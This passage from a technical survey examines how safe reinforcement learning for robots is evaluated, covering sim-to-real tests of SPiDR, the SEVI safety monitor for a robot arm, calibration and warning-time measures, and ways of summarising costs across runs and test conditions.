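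Tests on physical robots usually involve fewer trials and milder conditions than simulated tests, because every run takes real time and a bad failure can break the robot. *SAFTER* (2026), a method for safe navigation, uses 500 episodes in each unseen simulated environment but only 30 trials on each real map. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) is an exception, with 500 real trials on a wheeled robot. The robot completed its task in 98.3% of simulated runs and 90.0% of real ones, while its safety rate stayed almost the same, at 99.1% and 99.2%. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the trials tested the policy against real sensor noise and motor delays but not against a new arrangement of obstacles.

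### SPiDR on a race car and a four-legged robot

Many engineers prepare a policy for the real world by domain randomization, which means training it in many simulators with randomly varied physics. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, point out that the average cost over these simulators can be lower than the cost on the real robot. They prove that the real cost is at most the simulated average plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics. Nobody can calculate that term without data from the robot, so SPiDR replaces it with a penalty based on how much the simulators disagree:

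$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the next state that simulator $i$ predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. When the small robot drives slowly in a straight line, grippy and slippery simulated floors give nearly the same next position, so the penalty is close to zero. In a fast, sharp turn, the predictions differ more and the penalty rises. The policy must keep this larger cost within the original budget. SPiDR-PPO, the safer method in the drawer test, uses this penalty.

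The penalty can miss errors that all the simulators share, because simulators that leave out the same effect can agree and still be wrong. The bound that As and colleagues derive for the mismatch has a separate term for such errors, which adding more simulators does not reduce. In one simulated test, though, they trained a car in simulators that ignored how tyres interact with the ground, then tested it in one that included this interaction. With the penalty, SPiDR still met the budget, while domain randomization exceeded it even with a much wider range of throttle settings.

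They then ran policies on two real robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 about the size of a dog. For each method, they trained five policies from different seeds.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal among three obstacles | Follow commands for speed and turning |
| Cost at each step | Kinetic energy when hitting an obstacle, plus 1 outside the arena | 1 if any joint is in the outer quarter of its range |
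| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| Domain randomization, in simulation | Within budget | Within budget |
| Domain randomization, on the robot | Over budget, 6.2 times SPiDR's cost | Over budget, 26.1 times SPiDR's cost |
| SPiDR, on the robot | Within budget | Within budget |

The domain randomization results are the clearest evidence in this field that a policy can meet its budget in simulation and still exceed it on the physical robot. The Go1 also met its budget only in simulation when As and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. Training the car with a smaller budget, even zero, did not bring its real cost within the limit.

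The ratios of 6.2 and 26.1 are less informative because they compare the two methods with each other instead of with the budget. A more cautious SPiDR policy would have made both ratios larger even if domain randomization had behaved the same.

The choice of $\lambda$ also complicates the claim that SPiDR is safe "zero-shot," meaning without practice on the real robot. As and colleagues start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it in trials on the robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. They argue that the first deployment is already safe if the initial $\lambda$ is large enough, and that the later trials only improve performance. This is reasonable, but the trials that test the final policy also helped to select it. Fixing $\lambda$ and testing again on a second car would give stronger evidence.

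The test conditions were also fairly easy. The car always started from roughly the same place, the goal and obstacles were fixed, and a motion-capture system measured the car's position. On the Go1, every policy received the same sequences of commands, which makes the comparison fairer. SPiDR completed all its Go1 trials without a fall, but 50 trials of only five policies cannot rule out a fall rate of several percent.

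### A safety monitor for a robot arm

A few dozen trials cannot cover every situation a robot will face, so engineers may add a monitor, a program that estimates danger while the robot runs and raises an alarm. The monitor is also a learned model, so a change in the environment can make it unreliable when it is needed most.

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested this with a robot arm that picks up a USB connector and plugs it into a slot. A violation occurs if the arm enters a forbidden region above the motherboard or presses too hard. The monitor is a safety critic, a network that receives two camera images, the arm's position, speed and contact forces, and the policy's proposed action. It estimates the risk of a future violation and its own uncertainty due to lack of data. The whole system is a shield, because a separate recovery policy takes over and moves the arm somewhere safer if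 either estimate exceeds its threshold.

The critic gets both numbers from a single calculation. Its network outputs a value $m$, which a standard formula converts into a risk between 0 and 1, and three more values that determine the uncertainty:

$$\text{uncertainty}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The value $\nu$ represents the amount of evidence behind the estimate. With $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=1$, for example, the uncertainty is 0.5 when $\nu=1$ and 0.05 when $\nu=10$. The threshold for the USB task was 0.45, so the recovery policy would take over when $\nu=1$, however low the estimated risk was.

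The arm averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour training session with SEVI, 35 with a monitor that estimated risk alone and 56 with no monitor. Final success rates were 83%, 68% and 71%, respectively. The task setup stayed the same in all these sessions. Shithil and Liu tested whether the critic remained reliable after a change by recording separate runs with unfamiliar objects nearby, different cable arrangements and a different visual layout around the slot.

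### Mahalanobis distance

To measure how different these altered runs were, Shithil and Liu used the Mahalanobis distance. Let $z$ be a list of numbers describing the present situation, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of such lists in familiar runs. Then

$$M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)} .$$

For a single number, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several numbers, it also accounts for which ones normally rise and fall together. Suppose the small robot's speed and motor current have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above their means, the distance is 2.1, because they normally rise together when the robot drives fast. If speed is two standard deviations above its mean and current is two below, the distance is 8.9. Neither reading is extreme on its own, but the combination is unusual and may mean the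 robot is sliding down a slope.

In *SEVI*, $z$ consists of the critic's internal features, the numbers in its network just before the output. Familiar USB runs had an average distance of about 1.2, and the altered runs had distances above 8.5, at least seven times that average.

The figures cannot be compared with distances from another system. The critic's last hidden layer has 256 features, so a typical familiar point would have a distance of about 16, the square root of 256. An average of 1.2 suggests that Shithil and Liu rescaled or compressed the features before computing the distances.

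*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also found this distance more stable than several alternatives for comparing what a robot sees with its past successful runs. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026), a study from a different field, cautions that the formula assumes familiar data form a roughly elliptical cloud, and that averaging over time can hide a brief spike. For example, if the distance is 12 for six steps of a 120-step run and 1.2 for the rest, the average is only 1.7.

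### Missed hazards and false alarms

A monitor can fail by staying silent before a violation or by raising an alarm in a safe run. The missed-hazard rate is the share of unsafe runs without an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs with one. Shithil and Liu report the shares that the critic classified correctly, from which both error rates follow:

| Task | Missed hazards, familiar | Missed hazards, altered | False alarms, familiar | False alarms, altered |
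|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block from a stack (simulated) | 8% | 27% | 6% | 12% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 34% | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Plugging in a USB connector (real) | 18% | 43% | 14% | 9% |

In all three tasks, the critic missed many more hazards after the change. On the real robot, it missed 43% of them, although the false-alarm rate fell. It still did better than the alternatives. One alternative, an ensemble that measures how much five trained critics disagree, missed 18% of hazards before the change and 57% after.

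Shithil and Liu summarise each result by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and safe runs classified correctly. For the USB task, it fell from 0.84 to 0.74. This drop understates the problem because fewer false alarms partly offset the extra missed hazards. Overall accuracy, the share of all runs classified correctly, would be an even worse measure. The next table applies the critic's USB error rates to 1,000 hypothetical runs, 20 of them unsafe.

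| Monitor | Missed hazards, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 20 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| SEVI's critic, familiar runs | about 4 | 137 | 86% | 84% |
| SEVI's critic, altered runs | about 9 | 88 | 90% | 74% |

The useless monitor has the highest overall accuracy. The critic's overall accuracy rises from 86% to 90% after the change, even though it misses more than twice as many hazards. Safe runs outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1, so a small drop in false alarms affects overall accuracy more than a large rise in missed hazards.

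The results do not show how much the uncertainty estimate helps. In the altered USB runs, the critic missed 46% of hazards and raised false alarms in 36% of safe runs with the estimate switched off, compared with 43% and 9% with it on. The estimate gives the critic a second reason to raise an alarm, so switching it on could not by itself have reduced false alarms. The two versions must also have differed in some other way, such as in their risk thresholds, and that difference could explain part of the improvement.

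### Calibration and warning time

If a monitor gives a probability, it should match how often the event happens. Among actions with an estimated risk of 10%, about one in ten should lead to a violation. Expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Lower values are better for both measures.

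Two other scores measure how well a monitor ranks cases. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as an unsafe one, ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Average precision measures how free the top of the ranking is from false alarms. Shithil and Liu report these results for the USB task:

| Measure | SEVI, familiar | SEVI, altered | Ensemble, familiar | Ensemble, altered |
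|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average precision | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.21 |

SEVI's critic is clearly better calibrated than the ensemble, and its calibration got only slightly worse after the change. But a well-calibrated monitor can still miss hazards. If 5% of cases are unsafe, a monitor that always predicts a 5% risk has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.048, even though it cannot distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones.

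The fall in average precision from 0.96 to 0.39 is hard to interpret. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of positive cases, so the score drops when positives become rarer, even if the monitor is just as good. Shithil and Liu do not report that share. They also mention separate AUROC and precision scores for confidence and for unfamiliar conditions, so the familiar and altered columns may measure different tasks.

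An alarm is useful only if the warning time, from the alarm to the violation, is longer than the robot needs to stop or recover. *SEVI* instead reports detection time, which is the time from the start of the run to the alarm, divided by the run's maximum length. Its value of 0.26 on the real robot means an alarm after about 31 of 120 steps, or 3.1 seconds. If the violation comes at step 40, the arm has 0.9 seconds to react, but if it comes at step 25, the alarm is too late. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would have the best possible detection time. Shithil and Liu marked the moment of failure in each real run, so they could have calculated warning time from the same data.

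Computing speed mattered little here because the arm made a decision only every 100 milliseconds. The critic needed 2.6 milliseconds per decision and the ensemble needed 8.2.

### Novelty and danger

A large Mahalanobis distance shows that a situation is new to the critic, not that it is dangerous. If somebody repaints the floor around the small robot, the distance may rise sharply for a camera-based critic even though the robot drives as safely as before. A film of oil that the camera cannot detect may leave the distance unchanged while the robot slides into a hazard. The distance also depends on which features the critic learned, so retraining the critic can change it even if the room stays the same.

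In the USB tests, the altered runs were far from the familiar ones, yet the critic raised no alarm in 91% of the safe altered runs. Its uncertainty evidently stayed below the threshold in most of them. No alarm was needed in those runs, but the critic also raised none in 43% of the unsafe runs, which left the arm unprotected.

Another experiment separates novelty from danger more directly. Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of the connector getting stuck between two ports, then tested them on 50 new recordings of the same failure. Uncertainty fell steadily as the number of training recordings grew, although every test run ended in failure. An estimate of missing data should behave this way, but uncertainty alone would therefore be a poor alarm for common, well-documented failures, which the risk estimate has to catch.

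*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) detects faults in a robot by combining errors in its predicted motion with a signal from a model's internal features, but the feature signal became less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports more favourable evidence for a different signal, disagreement within an ensemble of critics, which rose as a simulated four-legged robot met uneven ground, noise and pushes.

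Distance is most useful for plotting a severity curve, which shows the share of hazards the monitor misses at each distance. *SEVI* reports that in the USB task the monitor missed 18% of hazards at a distance of about 1.2 and 43% at a distance somewhere above 8.5. Runs with only a moved cable or a single new object might fill in the range between these two points, where an operator would have to decide when to stop relying on the monitor.

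## Turning many test results into a score

Testing a policy in many environments produces too many results to compare one by one. Chen and colleagues ran each algorithm through 11,000 test episodes in their main grid. A tester has to summarise such results over the steps of an episode, over training runs and over test conditions, and the choice of summary at each level can change which policy looks safest.

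### Unbroken violations within an episode

An episode's total cost does not show how that cost was spread over the steps. Suppose the small robot drives two 50-step episodes and spends 12 steps of each in hazards. In the first, it gets stuck in a hazard for 12 steps in a row. In the second, it enters four hazards for three steps each. If the robot can survive five steps in a row in a hazard but not ten, it survives only the second episode.

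Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that separates these cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). Let $m_\tau$ be the longest unbroken run of costly steps in episode $\tau$, and $l_\tau$ the length of the episode. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\tau\,\in\,\text{batch}} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}, \qquad \text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}[\text{MCC}].$$

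The two episodes above have values of 12/50 = 0.24 and 3/50 = 0.06. The algorithm collects a batch of episodes before each policy update, and the batch's value is the highest among its episodes. EMCC averages the batch values over each third of training. In their results, Eckel and colleagues average only the worst tenth of the batches.

The measure was tested in Circle2D, a set of simple tasks in which a point moves towards the centre of a circular forbidden zone. Each step inside the zone costs 1, an episode lasts at most 50 steps, and the cost budget is 5. The table shows the results for two Lagrangian methods on Circle2D-1, averaged over three seeds.

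| | SAC-Lag | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode after training | 3.32 | 9.39 |
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.43 | 0.22 |

SAC-Lag finished with a lower cost than TRPO-Lag, but its worst violations were longer throughout training. In the last third of training, they still averaged about 21 steps in a row, compared with 11 for TRPO-Lag.

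A policy with a low EMCC can still be unsafe. TRPO-Lag learned to cross the forbidden zone by the shortest route, so its violations were short but it never met the budget. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

On PointGoal, the order was reversed. SAC-Lag's final cost was 57.07 and TRPO-Lag's was 27.07, but SAC-Lag's EMCC in the last third was 0.10 and TRPO-Lag's was 0.39. Part of the EMCC gap may come from how EMCC is defined, because TRPO-Lag collected ten episodes per batch and SAC-Lag only one, and the highest of ten values is usually higher than a single value. The larger batches also tended to raise TRPO-Lag's EMCC on Circle2D-1, so batch size cannot explain SAC-Lag's longer violations there.

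Dividing the number of unsafe steps by the episode's length prevents a robot from improving its score by crashing early. But three unsafe steps in a four-step episode then score 0.75, while 300 in a 1,000-step episode score 0.30. The raw count is easier to compare with the number of unsafe steps a robot can survive.

Eckel and colleagues designed EMCC for training in an environment that does not change. To use it under shift, a tester would freeze the policy, replace the thirds of training with test conditions, and run the same number of episodes per batch in each condition. If the disturbance alters the control rate, the length of a violation should be measured in seconds. Costs that are not just 0 or 1 need a threshold, because otherwise a coffee mug tilted by one degree counts the same as one lying on its side. In attack tests, the attacker should search for the longest unbroken violation.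 The maximum-cost attack aims to maximize total cost, so a short violation under it is weak evidence that no attack can cause a long one.

### How often episodes stay within budget

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores based on whole episodes. Tail feasibility is the share of episodes in the last 20% of training that stay within the cost budget. "Tail" here means the end of training, not the high end of the cost distribution. Feasible return is the average reward of the episodes that stayed within budget.

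The table gives the paper's results for PointGoal, with a budget of 25 and six seeds. SteinGate, the paper's own method, stops pursuing reward whenever recent episode costs differ too much from a safe reference pattern. EVO models the most extreme costs, while Saute and Simmer include the remaining budget in the policy's input. The last column is the product of the two scores, which equals the average reward if every episode over budget counts as zero.

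| Method | Tail feasibility | Feasible return | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.258 | 19.21 | 4.96 |
| EVO | 0.988 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| Saute | 0.563 | 14.26 | 8.03 |
| Simmer | 0.858 | 12.33 | 10.58 |
| SteinGate | 0.987 | 9.77 | 9.64 |

CPO has the highest feasible return, but that average covers only the quarter of its episodes that stayed within budget. Those episodes may have had easier layouts, with few hazards between the robot and the goal. Feasible returns for different methods are therefore averages over different layouts. It would be fairer to compare two methods only on layouts where both stayed within budget.

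Simmer has the highest product, so it ranks first if a violation only wastes the episode. If each violation also does damage worth more than about 7 points of reward, SteinGate ranks first. The choice therefore depends on how much damage a violation does to the operator, which neither score measures.

Tail feasibility counts a cost of 26 and a cost of 900 as the same failure. SteinGate's training also treats them alike, because it clips every cost at the budget. Chemingui and colleagues argue that once the budget is exceeded, the size of the excess is secondary. That is reasonable if any breach destroys the robot, but not if every step does more damage.

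Both scores also describe a policy that is still learning in the nominal environment. For a frozen policy in an altered environment, the equivalent of tail feasibility is the satisfaction rate over episodes.

### Variation between training runs

An average over training runs can hide a run that violated the constraint. On Circle2D-2, the method WCSAC had a mean cost of 3.49 over three seeds, within the budget of 5. Eckel and colleagues report that some of its runs ignored the forbidden zone while the others ended with a cost of zero. The mean therefore probably comes from one run with a cost of about 10.5 and two with none.

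Few studies train enough policies to find such runs reliably. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". If one run in four produces a dangerous policy, a study has a 42% chance of missing the problem with three runs and a 24% chance with five.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes measuring spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and risk with CVaR, the average of a chosen worst fraction of results.

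| What varies | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Performance during one training run | Interquartile range of the changes between evaluations | CVaR of the drops between evaluations, and of the falls from the best level so far |
| Results of different training runs | Interquartile range | CVaR of final performance |
| Episodes of a fixed policy | Interquartile range | CVaR |

They need both because the interquartile range leaves out extreme values. Policy A's ten episodes had costs of 0, 0, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20, 40 and 120, which give an interquartile range of 13.5. It would still be 13.5 if the last episode's cost had been 1,200.

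In simulated walking and reaching tasks, with 30 training runs per algorithm, SAC and TD3 had the best median reward but ranked relatively poorly for spread and risk after training. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the same statistics, applying the interquartile range to training runs and CVaR to the episodes of trained policies.

Chan and colleagues wrote their statistics for reward. High cost is bad, so a tester who applies them to cost has to take the worst fraction from the highest values. For trained policies, Chan and colleagues normalise by dividing by median performance, but the median cost of a good policy may be zero, so the tester should divide by the cost budget instead.

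### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined how much published comparisons depend on luck. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small groups of runs from the results and treated each group as a separate study. The median score across games varied so much between groups that a reliable comparison would have needed about 50 to 100 runs, while most published studies had used three or five.

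"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less between repeated studies than the median, and a few exceptional scores cannot dominate it as they can dominate the mean.

They also recommend bootstrap intervals. The computer draws a new set of runs from the observed ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores forms the interval. The "stratified" version draws runs separately within each task.

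The bootstrap can only resample the results it has. In a check against 200 runs of one algorithm, its intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default, but notes that it generally needs more data than intervals that assume a particular distribution. The bootstrap is especially weak for estimating the worst run, because no resampled result can be worse than the worst one observed.

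To calculate a confidence interval for a training method, the tester should resample whole training runs instead of individual episodes. Testing five separately trained policies for 20 episodes each gives 100 episodes but only five independent results for the method. Treating the episodes as 100 independent results would make the interval too narrow.

Comparing many algorithms also raises the risk of false findings. Twenty algorithms form 190 pairs, so testing every pair at a 5% error rate would produce about nine or ten false differences even if all the algorithms were equally good. Chan and colleagues recommend a correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false.

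### Whether to trim the extremes

Trimming is usually unsuitable for a safety score because it may remove the dangerous runs. Suppose eight training runs produce policies with mean costs of 6, 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 40 and 120. The mean is 27.5, which exceeds a budget of 25. The interquartile mean discards the two lowest and two highest costs and gives 11.5, which is within the budget. It would still be 11.5 if the highest cost were 10,000.

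Pooling across tasks can hide even more failures. If an algorithm greatly exceeds the budget in every run on two of eight tasks and stays within it on the other six, the interquartile mean discards every failure.

Agarwal and colleagues designed the measure to compare typical performance, and it still works well for the reward column of a safety report. The bad runs matter most to an operator who plans to retrain the robot regularly, since each retraining may produce another policy like the last two. An operator who will use only one of the eight policies should instead test that policy on episodes not used to select it.

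Another of their measures, the optimality gap, adapts more naturally to safety. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. For cost, the equivalent is the mean excess over the budget, with results within the budget counted as zero so that a very safe run cannot offset a dangerous one.

### Five conditions and two policies

Fujimoto and colleagues point out that neither of these sets of recommendations assumes a distribution shift at test time. When the tester adds altered environments, the results also have to be combined across conditions. Suppose two policies, C and D, have these mean costs in five conditions, with a budget of 25:

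- Policy C: 5, 10, 15, 20 and 100.
- Policy D: 28, 28, 28, 30 and 31.

| Summary across conditions | Policy C | Policy D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 30 | 29 | D |
| Worst condition | 100 | 31 | D |
| CVaR, worst 40% of conditions | 60 | 30.5 | D |
| Mean excess over budget | 15 | 4 | D |
| Conditions within budget | 80% | 0% | C |
| Median cost | 15 | 28 | C |

D has the lower mean, worst case, CVaR and mean excess, but it exceeds the budget in every condition. C meets the budget in four of the five conditions and exceeds it by 75 in the other. As with policies A and B, which one is safer depends on how harm grows with cost. C is safer if any breach destroys the robot, while D is safer if harm is proportional to the excess.

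The mean also treats all five conditions as equally common. If C's bad condition is a flooded floor, which occurs on 1% of days, and the other four conditions are equally common, C's mean cost is 13.4. That mean stays within budget as long as floods occur on less than about 14% of days. D's mean exceeds the budget however common each condition is. The worst-case cost does not depend on these frequencies, so it is more relevant when an attacker can choose the condition. As with an uncertainty set, adding a harsher condition can only raise the worst-case cost.

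Mean excess should cover all the conditions, including those within budget. Averaging only over the conditions that exceed the budget can make an improvement look like a deterioration. Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy exceeds it in two conditions, with costs of 26 and 45. The average excess in those two is 10.5. If the first cost falls to 24, only the second condition is counted and the average rises to 20.

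Testers need to specify whether a satisfaction rate counts conditions or episodes. For example, a condition with nine episodes of zero cost and one with a cost of 200 has a mean cost of 20. If the cost limit is between 20 and 200, the condition satisfies it on average, but only 90% of the episodes do.

### What equal weights do

When testers try many versions of one disturbance, a simple average gives that disturbance too much influence. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem in RobustRLlib by averaging results first across the settings of each factor, such as gravity, then across the factors within each task, and finally across tasks, weighting each task equally.

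For the algorithms that learn by interacting with a simulator, three tasks (hopping, running and walking) account for 72 of the 110 conditions. Staged averaging reduces their share of the score from 65% to 50%, which is still large because arm control, maze navigation and driving have only one task each. Individual conditions also have unequal weights. A change to the robot arm's motor strength counts three times as much as a change to the hopping robot's gravity, because the arm task has fewer factors and fewer settings for each.

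These weights do not reflect how often each condition occurs in use, and they can hide a complete failure. If altered gravity cuts the hopping robot's score from 100 to 0, the overall score falls by only 5.6 points.

Similarly, equal scores on the common scale do not represent equal achievements on different tasks. A score of 100 means expert performance on the hopping task, but on one of the mazes it means matching an ordinary algorithm's performance in the unaltered environment.

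Dividing each cost by its budget, as Safety-Gymnasium does, gives a common scale on which 1 is the limit. Averaging these costs across tasks would still be a mistake, because a policy that scores 0.2 on one task and 1.6 on another would average 0.9 and appear compliant despite breaking the second task's limit.

### The cost-to-reward ratio

Some scores combine cost and reward as well as test results. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present SafeQIL, a method that learns from 40 human demonstrations without ever observing the cost. To compare it with similar methods, they divide the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage reduction in reward, both relative to SAC, an ordinary algorithm without a constraint:

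$$\rho = \frac{(C_{\text{SAC}}-C)/C_{\text{SAC}}}{(R_{\text{SAC}}-R)/R_{\text{SAC}}} .$$

A higher ratio means a larger safety gain for each percent of reward given up. The table shows the results for CarPush2, in which a simulated car must push an object to a goal while avoiding hazards. ICRL and VICRL infer the constraint from the demonstrations, while SAC-GAIL imitates them. The human's ratio is calculated here with the same formula.

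| Method | Reward | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.50 | 245.36 | |
| ICRL (second configuration) | 1.15 | 178.81 | 1.16 |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.76 | 87.97 | 1.30 |
| SafeQIL | −0.62 | 57.20 | 0.54 |
| VICRL | −9.05 | 55.80 | 0.11 |
| Human demonstrator | 7.46 | 0.00 | −0.25 |

ICRL has more than twice SafeQIL's ratio, although its cost is three times as high. The formula does not include a cost budget, so a method can score well while far exceeding any acceptable limit. None of the learned policies would meet the usual budget of 25 for such tasks.

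The human has the lowest ratio despite having no violations and the highest reward, because beating SAC on both measures makes the denominator negative. The ratio is also unstable when little reward is lost. A method that cuts cost by 1% and reward by 0.1% scores 10, far above every method in the table.

Papadopoulos and Vouros add a "robust" version that uses the mean cost plus one standard deviation and the mean reward minus one standard deviation. This penalises inconsistent methods and puts SafeQIL ahead of ICRL on CarPush2, at 0.37 against 0.23. The adjusted cost is not an upper bound, although they describe it as one. On CarButton1, SafeQIL's cost over three seeds was 70.11 with a standard deviation of 72.96, which gives an adjusted cost of 143.07. Since costs cannot be negative, the worst of the three seeds must have averaged at least 145, which is above the adjusted cost.

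### One number or a profile

A single number helps an operator who has to choose one policy, because nobody can compare 20 algorithms by reading thousands of results. Fixing the score before testing also prevents researchers from searching afterwards for the measure that favours their own method. Chan and colleagues kept the number of adjustable settings in their statistics small for this reason.

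Ranking the algorithms on each measure and averaging the ranks gives each algorithm a single score. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for simulated epidemic control, combining Chan and colleagues' reliability statistics with measures specific to epidemics. The same algorithm ranked first with and without the reliability statistics, which makes that choice more convincing. But ranks discard the size of each difference. Costs of 24, 26 and 900 become ranks 1, 2 and 3, which don't show which algorithms stayed within the cost budget or how much worse the third one was.

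A performance profile keeps this information. Agarwal and colleagues plot the share of runs that score above each level. For cost, the curve shows the share of conditions whose cost exceeds each level. At a cost of 25, the share is 20% for policy C and 100% for policy D. At a cost of 50, it is still 20% for C but 0% for D. The curves cross, which is why the ranking depends on the summary. If one policy's curve were never above the other's, that policy would do at least as well on every summary in the table for C and D.

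Agarwal and colleagues found that profiles often cross on large benchmarks, and that the order of well-known Atari algorithms depended on the measure. Ranking by one number therefore often involves choosing which results matter most. A report should present the profile first and explain that choice with any ranking. For example, an operator might reject every policy that exceeds the budget in any expected condition and rank the rest by reward, a rule that would reject both C and D.

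The sample table below reports one training method for the small robot, with a budget of 25. The results are invented and assume ten training runs, with 100 episodes per run in each condition and the same layouts throughout. The attack row gives results for the most harmful of several attacks, each redesigned for every policy. The last two columns average the worst 10% of episodes.

| Condition | Reward | Mean cost (95% interval) | Mean cost of worst run | Episodes within budget | Cost, worst 10% | Longest stay in a hazard, worst 10% |
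|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal floor | 20.1 | 12 (9–15) | 19 | 91% | 62 | 31 steps |
| 20% less grip | 18.7 | 17 (13–22) | 31 | 82% | 85 | 44 steps |
| Random lidar errors, up to 5 cm | 19.6 | 14 (11–18) | 23 | 88% | 70 | 35 steps |
| Commands three steps late | 15.2 | 23 (16–31) | 43 | 71% | 120 | 88 steps |
| Lidar attack, up to 5 cm | 21.3 | 96 (70–121) | 160 | 8% | 240 | 190 steps |

With less grip, the method meets the budget on average, but at least one of its ten policies exceeds it. With late commands, the interval includes 25, so ten runs are too few to tell whether the method meets the budget. The attack raises both cost and reward, as the maximum-reward attack did in Car-Run.
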